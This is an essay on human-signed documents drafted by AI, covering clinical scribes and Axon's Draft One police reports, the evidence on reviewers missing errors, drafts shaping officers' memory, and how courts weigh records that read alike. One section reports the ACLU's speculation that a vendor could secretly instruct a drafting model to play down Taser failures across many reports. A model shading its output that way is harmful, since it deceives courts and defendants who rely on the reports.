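In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders read the edits in 200 notes, because word counts can't show whether an edit corrected a dose or tidied a sentence. Most of the 713 edits they coded concerned clinical content. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medications and 26 percent diagnoses, with some edits in several categories. Only 12 percent involved terminology and 7 percent style.

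In one example, the draft listed a patient's dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed "one pump" to 500 milligrams. Nothing in the draft's wording suggests that number, so the clinician must have remembered it or looked it up. Edits like this are the best evidence that a signer added information from outside the draft. But the coders had no recordings and could not tell whether an edit corrected a mistake, added something nobody had said aloud or introduced a new error. They also studied only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages don't measure how often clinicians check drafts.

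The same team interviewed 30 frequent or especially engaged users for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, some of them serious. One draft had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. However, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 wanted notes that looked professional or were quicker to read. One user had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently, not because of a new observation of the patient.

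Billing requirements can even make notes more alike. A neurosurgeon described making sure the patient's history recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. The statement may well be true, but every surgeon who deals with that insurer has a reason to add it.

Editing can also change whether a reader can tell who observed what. Zhou and colleagues' study of stigmatising language lists "states" and "apparently", presumably because they can cast doubt on a patient's account. Clinicians' edits raised the count of "states" from 360 to 1,674 and of "apparently" from at most 38 to 1,148. These words also often show that the clinician is passing on what somebody else said. Other edits removed such signs. Guo and colleagues' coders found that clinicians deleted phrases like "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition", and Cho and colleagues found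 that the word "reports" became less common. The studies don't show which tendency was stronger.

### Errors that clinicians found themselves

In two pilots, clinicians judged drafts of notes on their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18.0 percent of these drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and remarks that the scribe had misattributed or should have left out in 9.3 percent. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3 percent, had an error that could have caused serious harm if it had stayed in the note. The physicians reported no problems in 68 percent of the drafts they rated.

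The pilot counted errors in the drafts, not those that remained after the physicians signed. A separate measure from the vendor shows how much physicians edited 960 notes. They changed a median of 9.0 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports how clinicians at Hawaii Pacific Health assessed 494 notes. They gave 86.6 percent of the notes one of the two highest accuracy ratings. They reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 83.6 percent, including 21.1 percent that they did not edit. UK general practitioners seem to find errors more often. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 users, 44 percent reported errors in 10 to 30 percent of their AI documentation.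 In the same survey, 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of their AI documentation, and 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or less.

Clinicians reviewing their own notes can report only the errors they notice, and Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their safety results prone to bias. In one test using staged visits, where researchers could check notes against a recording, the average note had about sixteen errors. Some of those were probably too minor for a busy physician to report, but the difference from self-review, where two-thirds of drafts had no reported errors, is still large.

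A reviewer can rely only on her memory to catch an omission, perhaps after seeing ten other patients. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that if a note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it.

A clinician's memory may also contain the same mistake as the draft. If an interpreter mistranslates a patient, as in the visits that Rabotin and colleagues scripted, a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language could check the note against everything she understood and find nothing wrong.

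An AI scribe may also leave the doctor with less to compare the draft against. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that writing a note is part of clinical reasoning, because the doctor decides what matters and tests possible explanations while summarising. A doctor who only reads a summary may not form her own view of some details.

Review can still work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That result may not carry over to AI scribes, because a language model's mistakes usually fit the text around them, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence absurd.

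### Accurate or unread

A lightly edited draft may have needed little correction, or the clinician may not have checked it. The same doubt arises when a police supervisor approves a report without changes.

Physicians at UC Davis left 14.9 percent of drafts unchanged, and the editing data fit two explanations equally well. They may have read every draft and left these alone because they were fine, in which case the unchanged notes contained no errors that a careful reader could have noticed. Or they may have changed something in every draft they read and signed the rest unread. If the unread drafts were typical, 32 percent of them had at least one problem of the kind physicians reported, and about 4.8 percent of all notes (0.149 × 0.32) would have entered the record with an error that a reading could have caught.

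Some evidence suggests that most clinicians do not sign AI drafts without reading them. Physicians found no problem in 68 percent of the drafts they rated but left only 15 percent of notes unedited. If the two samples are comparable, they edited at least half of all drafts despite having no error to report, so they must have read at least part of those drafts. Even heavy editing does not prove that they checked the facts, because a doctor can shorten a paragraph without noticing the wrong dose in it, and a complete rewrite may keep every mistaken fact.

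Researchers could use recordings to distinguish between the two explanations. They would check each unedited draft against its recording, count the errors, and compare the drafts clinicians changed with those they left alone. If clinicians check the drafts, the unchanged ones should have had far fewer errors than the changed ones. Any drafts signed unread should have about as many errors as the rest. Counting the errors that remain in the signed notes would give d directly. For example, if the drafts had 100 errors and 40 remained in the signed notes, clinicians caught 60 percent. The work would have to start quickly in a system like Hawaii's, where the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days.

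Logs of how long a draft was on screen would help too. A 205-word section takes most of a minute to read, so a clinician who signs it after five seconds has not read it all, though a long delay could mean the clinician was interrupted. Total documentation time is much less informative, because it doesn't show how much of that time was spent checking drafts. Clinicians at five US hospitals who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a drop of 10 percent, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, but this doesn't show how much checking they did.

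UC Davis is comparing its vendor's editing measure with physicians' ratings of the drafts. This could show whether physicians edit the drafts they consider poor, but it can't reveal the mistakes they overlook, because the same physician does both the editing and the rating. Sorin and Klang propose tracking errors into later notes, referrals and AI summaries, where another clinician might notice something the signer missed.

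### Whether clinicians' notes have become more alike

The closest evidence comes from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. In a preprint, Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) compared 6,026 outpatient notes from before and after clinicians there began using one of two AI scribes, Nuance's DAX or Abridge. They compared each clinician's later notes with that clinician's earlier ones, so personal style should not explain the differences.

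The history of the patient's illness changed most. With both scribes it became longer, with more complex sentences, less ambiguous words and closer links between one sentence and the next. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. The assessment and plan, which often follows a template, changed less, and its changes were less consistent. The effects varied with the vendor and with the clinician's role and specialty.

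Li and colleagues interpret the more predictable histories as a sign of standardisation. This is plausible because notes that are all close to a language model's predictions have less room to differ from each other. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts a note, not how similar the note is to other clinicians' notes. Longer text also tends to have lower perplexity because the model has more context for predicting the next word.

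No published study appears to have measured how similar different clinicians' notes were to one another before and after they adopted a scribe. A researcher could pair notes by different clinicians about similar visits and calculate the average similarity of the pairs. Let B and A be the averages before and after adoption for clinicians who use the scribe, and b and a the averages over the same periods for clinicians who do not. The scribe's effect would then be

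(A − B) − (a − b).

Subtracting the second difference removes the effect of changes that applied to everyone, such as a new template or billing rule. Repeating the calculation with the unedited drafts instead of the signed notes would show how much variety the clinicians' editing restores.

Suitable notes for part of this work may already exist in Boston. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared primary care notes written with an AI scribe, with a human scribe and with neither. Doctors who used human scribes also signed notes that someone else had drafted, but those drafts did not all come from the same model, so their notes would be an especially useful comparison.

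## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers also sign accounts that a language model has drafted, and a judge may rely on these accounts to decide whether someone stays in jail. The best-known product is Draft One, launched in April 2024 by Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers. Much like an AI scribe, it transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative, which the officer completes and signs. An arrest often involves several officers, and each may write a report. If the reports agree, a prosecutor will usually treat each as support for the others.

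### From the camera to the signed report

Resch's *Generative Suspicion* explains to defence lawyers how the reports are drafted. The transcript is ready within minutes of the incident. The officer picks one of 12 types of crime, enters how serious the offence was and whether there was an arrest, and receives a narrative in the form of an ordinary police report. At launch the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to the law review site Jotwell. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) notes that vendors do not disclose the algorithms that select and arrange the details, even to the police.

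Draft One uses only the audio. Axon's product manager told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that audio usually gives a more complete account because officers tend to arrive after the crime and spend their time talking to victims and witnesses. Relying on audio is reasonable for a stolen bicycle but a poor fit for an arrest in which the dispute is about what a suspect did with his hands. According to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, some other products have the officer type in the facts or answer spoken questions, and a few systems also analyse the video.

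Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft that describes a traffic stop in the first person, as if the officer had written it. The draft has seven gaps in square brackets, where the officer must add details such as how he measured the car's speed and why he gave a warning instead of a ticket. An officer is most likely to add something the microphone missed when filling these gaps. But one of the finished sentences says the driver handed over his licence "without incident", which a transcript can support only by containing no sign of trouble.

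In its guide, Axon tells officers to narrate aloud during an encounter and "echo back" what suspects say so that the transcript captures more. Draft One can also insert an absurd sentence, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer has to remove. Removing it shows that the officer read that sentence, but errors such as a wrong street name or a missing "not" are much harder to spot.

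In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* from a television in the background, and the draft report described the officer turning into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest error the technology can make, since nobody would approve the report. It contrasts this error with a draft in which a suspect reaches "into" his waistband when he only reached toward it, a one-word difference that could help justify a shooting.

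Finally, the officer signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that he has reviewed it, then pastes the text into the department's system. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the draft disappears when he closes the window. California and Utah now require police to disclose that they used AI. Elsewhere, even the department may not know which reports were drafted with AI. Police officials in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had no way to search for such reports, and Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes agencies that switched off the features that would have identified them.

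### What depends on the report

A police report is often the only official account of an incident. A prosecutor reads it to choose the charges, and a judge reads it to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed a crime. The defence lawyer reads it before advising a client whether to accept a plea deal. If the client accepts, no officer testifies, and perhaps nobody compares the report with the video.

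Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, based the first full legal argument against AI drafting on this point. He is mainly concerned that a model trained to continue text plausibly may supply what the law requires, whether or not it happened. Suppose an officer searches a car, finds drugs, and only then remarks that he can smell cannabis. If the draft mentions the smell before the search, it gives the officer a reason for searching that he may not have had. An officer writing the report himself would have to lie or misremember to make the same change, while one reviewing a draft only has to overlook it. Ferguson uses the term "generative suspicion" for grounds for suspecting someone that come partly from a model's predictions.

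He also argues that someone who did not write an account is less able to answer for it, and that tedious paperwork discourages officers from making trivial arrests, so removing the tedium may lead to more of them. The only randomised trial of Draft One weakens this last prediction, because it found that the software did not save officers any time.

In her Jotwell review of Ferguson's article, Mary Fan objects that lawyers were reading "numbingly similar" police reports long before AI, because officers pasted in stock paragraphs and changed the names and dates. Ferguson accepts that many reports are little more than completed forms. Returning to that boilerplate would not help defendants. But a lawyer who has seen the same sentence in forty reports can ask the officer about it. A model can word the same unsupported inference differently in each report, which makes the repetition harder to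 notice, just as a search for copied text can miss an old finding in a rewritten medical note.

### Two officers at one scene

Suppose two officers stop a car. Officer Reed is at the driver's window, and Officer Cole is behind the car, where she cannot see the driver's hands. Reed shouts, "He's reaching under the seat." Both cameras record the shout, and both AI drafts include the statement that the driver reached under the seat. Cole remembers the shout, finds nothing wrong with the statement, and signs. The prosecutor now has two signed reports of a movement that only one officer could have seen.

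A police sergeant in Oklahoma City told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that his Draft One report was better than he could have written and "100% accurate". It included a fact he did not remember hearing, another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car. That detail helps a detective looking for the car, but it creates a problem for a lawyer comparing the two officers' reports, because a match on the colour may come from a single remark that both officers' microphones recorded. The more officers narrate aloud, as Axon advises, the more often one officer's observations will end up in a colleague's draft.

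Police have always been able to create this problem by talking to each other before they write their reports. In both cases, attributing each statement to the person who made it would solve much of the problem. If Cole's report read "Officer Reed shouted that the driver was reaching under the seat", readers would not count Cole as a second eyewitness.

Suppose the prosecutor starts out 50 percent confident that the movement happened, and an officer with a clear view reports it 90 percent of the time if it happened and 10 percent of the time if it did not. Reed's report raises the prosecutor's confidence to 90 percent. If Cole had also had a clear view and had written her own account, her agreement would raise it to 99 percent. But the sentence was already in her draft, so her signature is evidence only to the extent that she would have removed the sentence if it were false. If the chance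 of that is one in five, the likelihood ratio of her signature is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and the prosecutor's confidence rises only to 92 percent.

The drafts can also share mistakes that neither officer made. If a driver says, "I'm not getting out until you tell me why you stopped me," the model may describe him as uncooperative in both reports. Both transcripts may also lose the "don't" in "I don't have a gun". Having two microphones in different places gives some protection against transcription errors, since a passing lorry may drown out a word on only one recording. But often the whole scene is noisy. An ACLU (2024) white paper cites customer reports that Draft One does worse in loud places, during pursuits and when there is radio chatter, all of which tend to affect every camera at the scene.

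In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a Draft One report that placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. They did not explain the error. If a model can make this mistake because a dispatcher reads out a name over the radio, every officer with a radio could sign a report that wrongly places the same person at the scene.

Published tests of police tools compare reports on different incidents, so it is unknown how often two drafts about the same incident contain the same error. The closest figures come from the experiments on medical scribes, where errors in repeated drafts by one model had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. Two officers' drafts start from different recordings, so their errors may well be less correlated.

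Agreement between the officers still corroborates a fact if it reached the two reports by separate routes.

| What both reports contain | Where it probably came from | What the second report adds |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's breath smelled of alcohol, though neither officer mentioned it aloud | Each officer typed it in | A second observation, unless the officers conferred |
| Two neighbours, whom the officers interviewed separately, describe the same argument | Two conversations | A second witness, though one model wrote up both interviews |
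| The driver admitted to "two beers" | Two recordings of one voice | Some protection against a bad recording, but playing the audio is better |
| The driver reached under the seat, as one officer shouted at the time | One officer's words on two recordings | Only the second officer's check of the draft |
| The driver was uncooperative | The model's summary of one exchange | Almost nothing |

The table is of limited use to a prosecutor who has only the signed reports, because sentences the officer typed look the same as sentences the AI drafted. The prosecutor can ask each officer separately where they stood and what they saw, or watch both videos. Contradictions between the reports are still useful, because if Cole's report has the driver's hands on the wheel and Reed's has them under the seat, at least one officer must have departed from what the drafts had in common.

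### Supervisors who cannot tell

In most departments, a sergeant has to approve a report before it becomes official. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested this check in a triple-blind experiment. They recruited 92 reviewers with the rank of sergeant or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. All 80 came from an earlier randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department, which found that officers with Draft One wrote no faster than those without it, as KQED reported.

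The reviewers did not know which reports were AI-assisted, and their guesses were no better than chance (AUC 0.50). They approved about 22 percent of the AI-assisted reports and about 22 percent of the others, close to the share that supervisors in the field approve on the first attempt.

Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, with a p-value of 0.038. If Draft One made no difference to perceived accuracy, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 3.8 percent of the time. That would be moderate evidence if accuracy were the only measure, but there were six. If the six tests were independent and there were no real differences, at least one p-value would be this low 21 percent of the time (1 − 0.962⁶). The tests are not independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything, so the probability is between 4 and 21 percent. A common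 and rather strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083, well below 0.038. The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out accuracy before they saw the data.

Adams and colleagues also point out that the AI-assisted reports did worse on all six measures, with a p-value of 0.031. This sign test treats each measure as a coin toss, and six tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32. It again assumes independence, but the six marks one reader gives a report are much closer to one opinion than to six, so the test adds little to the result on accuracy. The combined quality score showed no difference.

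The size of the effect is uncertain too. Adams estimates that AI assistance moves a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile of perceived accuracy, but the reported p-value implies that the data are compatible with anything from roughly the 24th to the 49th. Perceived accuracy is also an opinion. An experienced sergeant may notice that a story is inconsistent, but only the recording or another outside source can show that the driver never reached under the seat.

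In the experiment, experienced police managers approved AI-assisted reports just as often as other reports, even though they rated them less complete, which is unsurprising when the drafts come only from a transcript. If they also thought the AI-assisted reports were less accurate, this made no difference to approval either. The ACLU's conclusion that AI prose may fool others but does not fool experienced police managers is therefore too generous to the managers. The approval figures are imprecise. If the ratings were spread evenly, only about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, and a real difference of up to ten percentage points could have gone undetected. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that a supervisor's approval filters out the problems that come with a draft.

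People who know about the tool view it more favorably. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the department after the New Hampshire trial and found that supervisors perceived noticeable improvements in report quality and completeness. The supervisors may have been judging the fluency of the text, although the AI-assisted reports in the blind experiment used more complex language and were harder to read. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* examined a different tool, which drafts witness statements for an English police force, and also found lower readability, along with some invented content in the first version.

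Axon's own study is more favourable. Axon asked 24 outside experts to rate 118 narratives, half of them from Draft One, without telling them which was which. On a five-point scale, Draft One scored higher on terminology (4.20 to 3.97, p = 0.033) and coherence (4.05 to 3.75, p = 0.019). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were about equal. Accuracy was not among the five measures. Under the same strict correction, five tests require a p-value below 0.01, so these two positive results also fail. The narratives came from customers who share data with Axon. Officers were not randomly assigned to use Draft One, so those who chose it may already have written differently from those who did not.

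The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Draft One may well fix grammar and spelling, which Axon counted as part of coherence, while leaving reports no more accurate or even slightly less accurate.

### How a draft can change what an officer remembers

If both the officer and the sergeant miss an error, the officer could in principle still correct it in court. That depends on the officer's memory, which the draft may have changed.

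In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report on it, which was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests and answered questions about how they perceived the incident. The false details made their memories significantly worse and influenced their view of what had happened, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

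As safeguards, the researchers also had some participants look actively for errors in the report and some watch body-camera footage. In the paper, they call these measures "largely effective" at reducing the harm. In a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, they more cautiously describe "partial protection". Both descriptions allow for some remaining effect, and an officer at the end of a shift will probably look for errors less diligently than a participant who has just been told to.

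The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer has lived through it and may remember it more firmly. But officers also face stress, long delays and many similar incidents, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. A false report can evidently distort memory even when AI did not write it. In two earlier experiments reported in *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), people read misleading reports in an officer's name. The reports misled them even when video footage did not support the reports, according to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage, witnesses can be misled*. A shared drafting model adds the chance that two witnesses read the same false detail, each in a report under their own name.

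A draft could also weaken testimony even if it contains no errors. In a podcast by the research institute RTI International, *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams argued that officers will remember less of an incident if they review a report instead of writing one. He is a former officer, and friends still call him about incidents he cannot recall because he never wrote about them. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said he most fears an officer answering a question in court with "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it". Neither cited an experiment on police officers, but the concern is plausible, and an officer who remembers little will depend more on the report when preparing to testify.

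In cross-examination, a defence lawyer compares what an officer says in court with what the officer wrote at the time, and a contradiction can undermine the case. Suppose the AI drafts for two officers, Reed and Cole, both wrongly said that the driver reached under the seat, and that each officer signed the report, reread it a year later and testified accordingly. The jury would hear two witnesses who agreed with each other and with their own reports. All four accounts could come from one mistaken sentence, in which case they would be no stronger as evidence than that sentence alone.

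Watching the footage before signing helps an officer catch errors in the draft, but it can also overwrite what the officer remembers. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* argues that unrestricted viewing makes reports less accurate and reduces their value as independent evidence. Police forces were debating this before Draft One existed. An officer whose memory has changed to match the video can no longer independently confirm what it shows, though he may at least avoid repeating false details from the AI draft.

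### One vendor's interests in every report

In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the ACLU in August, Stanley (2026) considers what would happen if errors in drafts were deliberate, though most are presumably accidents. The companies that sell drafting software also sell other police equipment, so they have an interest in how reports portray it. Axon, for example, makes Tasers, drones, cameras and licence plate readers. A model could leave out that a Taser failed, or describe its use in milder terms, in every department that bought the software.

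At least one vendor has already tried to influence what police leave out of their reports. Training slides by Vigilant Solutions, which sold licence plate readers, recommended that officers avoid mentioning the readers where they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report writer. Officers could ignore the slides, but a hidden instruction to a model would shape the first draft of each report. Stanley compares such an instruction to the engine software Volkswagen secretly used to cheat on emissions tests. He doubts that any report-writing company does this yet, and he offers no evidence that one does.

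His argument matters here mainly because comparing reports would not reveal such a tilt. If one officer plays down failed Taser shots, colleagues at the same scene may contradict him. If the model plays them down, the colleagues' drafts have the same omission, and so do reports from other cities that use it. Finding the omission would require checking the reports against video or hospital records, preferably a source that the vendor does not supply. A department that buys its cameras, Tasers and report software from Axon has fewer such sources than its officials may realize.

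Axon's study contains a hint that a drafting model can shift descriptions across many reports at once. The researchers counted "very active" words for what suspects did, such as "run" as opposed to "walk". Draft One narratives scored 0.76 on this measure, compared with 1.9 for officers' own narratives (p = 0.007). Axon suggests that the calmer wording better supports the presumption of innocence, which may be right if officers tend to exaggerate. But the model works from sound alone, which may not show whether a suspect ran, so some of the difference may be due to missing information. The incidents may also have differed between the two groups.

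Axon generally replies to critics that officers remain responsible for their reports. The company told GeekWire in a statement that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript, that the model is calibrated to minimise speculation, and that safeguards require officers to edit every report. This reply addresses concerns about invented details better than concerns about shared omissions, which are as hard for officers to notice as for clinicians.

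### What prosecutors have done

In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI. Officers there certify their reports under penalty of perjury, but chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark wrote that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review" (quoted in EFF, 2024). He feared devastating consequences if an officer testified to one. The experiment with the 92 supervisors is consistent with his view that reviewers will miss some errors, though nobody has shown how many such errors reach a prosecutor.

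Other prosecutors have warned police about AI-drafted reports without refusing them. In September 2026 the prosecutor of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged officers to "be cautious", according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). By then, a small but growing number of Michigan departments had adopted the drafting tools.

*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes a case in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which a court commissioner released a driver after the police report disclosed the use of AI. A state trooper had arrested the driver on October 29, 2026, after allegedly clocking him at over 100 miles an hour, smelling alcohol and seeing six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that the trooper had used a tool called Truleo AI and that the content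 reflected his own observations. The commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause. The prosecution could still go ahead.

Fenzel objected that he could not tell whose account the report was, though he found nothing false in it. The spokesman for the trooper's department declined to comment on the case, but in ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Raul Garcia, who represents the department, said that under its policy a trooper who uses AI remains the report's author. Troopers must check drafts against camera footage and other evidence, and a supervisor must review the result. The report may have been sound if the trooper followed that policy, but the court could not tell from the note at the end.

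On November 10, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a proposed disclosure. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) made it public two weeks later. Officers would declare that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for things like grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation, according to *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026).

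That wording suits a tool that tidies up an officer's notes. It fits Draft One poorly, because Draft One takes its facts from a recording before the officer has written anything. The Oklahoma City sergeant could not easily have signed it, because one of his facts came from a remark he did not remember hearing. A standard paragraph at the end of every report also cannot show which sentences in a particular report came from the officer. A judge can learn little from this cloned text, just as an auditor can learn little from a cloned examination.

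A second case followed within days. Police in Gilbert, who have used Draft One since autumn 2025, arrested a woman on November 12 after a family dispute involving a knife. The officer acknowledged using Draft One and said he or she had reviewed and edited the report. Fenzel said he rejected the felony charge because, in the officer's narrative, the woman made no specific threats and did not move toward the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but noted that "the weight of evidence is limited" because the report gave so little information about what the AI had contributed. Gilbert police said that officers must verify everything in a draft and that a supervisor approves the final report. The county attorney's liaison had already conceded in the November 10 email that prosecutors did not know exactly what judges would want in a disclosure.

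## How courts weigh records that read alike

Arizona prosecutors may be unsure what judges want to know about an AI draft, but judges have long had rules for records whose authors do not testify. An out-of-court statement is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. Without exceptions, this rule would keep out most hospital charts and business ledgers, so the Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern US federal trials and which many states have copied, include exceptions for routine records.

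### Why judges admit routine records

Rule 803(6) covers business records, including hospital records. Its conditions describe circumstances in which people usually write accurate records. A drafting model makes some of these conditions easier to meet and makes others weaker evidence that a record is accurate.

| Condition | Why it supports the record | What a drafting model changes |
|---|---|---|
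| Someone made the record at or near the time of the event | Memories are fresh | A draft that is ready minutes after a visit is better than one typed from memory that evening |
| The information came from a person with knowledge | Somebody saw or heard what the record describes | The model may add a sentence that nobody supplied |
| The business makes such records as a regular practice | Routine builds careful habits, and the business relies on the result | The practice is regular, but so are the model's mistakes |
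| The opponent has not shown that the source or method is untrustworthy | The other side can expose a bad record | The opponent has to know that a model was involved, and the draft may no longer exist |

Courts also expect each person who supplied information to have had a duty to report it. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court kept out a police report on a fatal motorcycle accident because the officer had based it on what bystanders told him, and bystanders, unlike officers, have no duty to report accurately.

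This condition is hard to apply to an AI draft. Suppose an officer's camera records a bystander saying that the driver ran a red light, and the draft reads "The driver ran a red light." A judge could exclude the sentence if the report named the bystander as the source, but without the name it looks like something the officer saw.

Rule 803(8) is a similar exception for public offices' records. It admits what an official observed under a legal duty to report, but in criminal cases it excludes what police observed, so a prosecutor generally has to call the officer as a witness. The hearsay rules do not apply to most pretrial decisions, such as those on probable cause and bail.

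A signature probably settles who is formally speaking. Under the federal rules, only a person can make a "statement", and a doctor who signs a draft adopts it as hers. She then formally counts as the person with knowledge for every sentence in the note, including any she never read.

### Admissible records that prove little

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether a jury may consider it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides the evidence's weight, meaning how much it should count.

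One cancer patient's notes said for days that she would receive heparin, although nobody had ordered it. If she had sued the hospital, each note could have qualified under Rule 803(6), because a clinician wrote it that day as part of the job. The judge applies the rule's conditions to one record at a time, and none of them concerns whether one note repeats another. Her lawyer would have had to argue to the jury that the later notes repeated the first, with the medication log as proof. A judge can exclude evidence that is needlessly repetitive or likely to mislead, but only after somebody has shown that the notes have a common source.

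The independence of records therefore mostly affects how much weight a court gives them. Some of the most detailed judicial discussion of independence comes from asylum cases, where the Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind the judge and the main dispute is often whether to believe the applicant.

### Two strangers with one story

An asylum applicant must persuade an immigration judge that she faces persecution at home, and sometimes her own account is almost the only evidence. The Second Circuit's *Mei Chai Ye v. United States Department of Justice* (2007) concerned a woman who said officials in China had twice forced her to have an abortion. The immigration judge, Alan Vomacka, remembered a similar statement from another case. He compared the two and marked 23 passages with strikingly similar wording and grammar, which appeared in nearly the same order in both statements.

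The lawyer, who represented both women, answered that similar accounts were to be expected because forced abortions were common in China. Vomacka accepted that many people might suffer the same persecution, but he did not expect two of them to write about it so similarly. He thought the chance of an accidental match might be "one in a million".

But coincidence is only one of the honest explanations. The Second Circuit listed four others:

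- Both applicants put true information into the same template.
- Both told their stories to the same scrivener, a person who writes for others, and he had one rigid style.
- The same translator, or a formulaic way of translating, made two different accounts sound alike.
- The other applicant copied this applicant's true statement.

The court distinguished similarities between strangers' applications from similarities among letters that one applicant submits from her supporters. The applicant chose the letters and is their obvious common source, but she may know nothing about a stranger's application. Judges must therefore be much more careful about holding a resemblance to it against her.

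The court nevertheless upheld Vomacka's decision. He had given the woman annotated copies of both statements and several chances to explain the matches, but she offered no evidence for an innocent explanation. Her lawyer asked to withdraw from the case after studying the annotations. Vomacka also had a specific reason to suspect fabrication. The woman's husband had testified that a "law firm" helped with the application, and Vomacka suspected that the firm sold invented stories.

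### The missing transcriber

The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of R-K-K-* (2015) turned Vomacka's approach into three steps for immigration judges across the country. The judge must first tell the applicant which similarities matter, provide copies of the documents and explain why the matches appear to undermine his credibility. The judge must then give the applicant a reasonable opportunity to explain the similarities, with extra time to find evidence if appropriate. Finally, the judge must weigh everything together. All of this must be on the record so that a higher court can check it.

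The applicant in that case said police in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had arrested him twice in 2010, accused him of helping Muslim terrorists, beaten him and released him after his father paid bribes. His brother had won asylum in 2009 with an account of two arrests, in 2004 and 2006. Both men wrote that remembering the first arrest made them "start shivering", and both said they had refused to sign a blank piece of paper. Their statements also contained the same spelling mistakes. The brother had written "we" and "us" because police arrested his wife with him the second time. The applicant used the same pronouns, although he said he had been arrested alone. His statement also had gaps in the spacing, as if someone had deleted words from his brother's.

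One brother explained that the two had similar backgrounds and had used the same transcriber, who may have added his own "flair for words and syntax". The immigration judge gave him about three months to find the transcriber, but he produced neither the transcriber nor a written statement from him. The other brother first testified that the transcriber had worked from a Hindi version, then took this back. The judge believed neither brother, and the board upheld the decision.

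The pronouns and gaps are strong evidence that somebody edited the brother's statement to make the applicant's, but much weaker evidence that the arrests never happened. A lazy transcriber could have reused an old file for a client whose story was true, which is close to the template explanation that the board allows. The missing transcriber was the one person who might have settled the question, so the outcome depended heavily on the applicant's failure to produce him.

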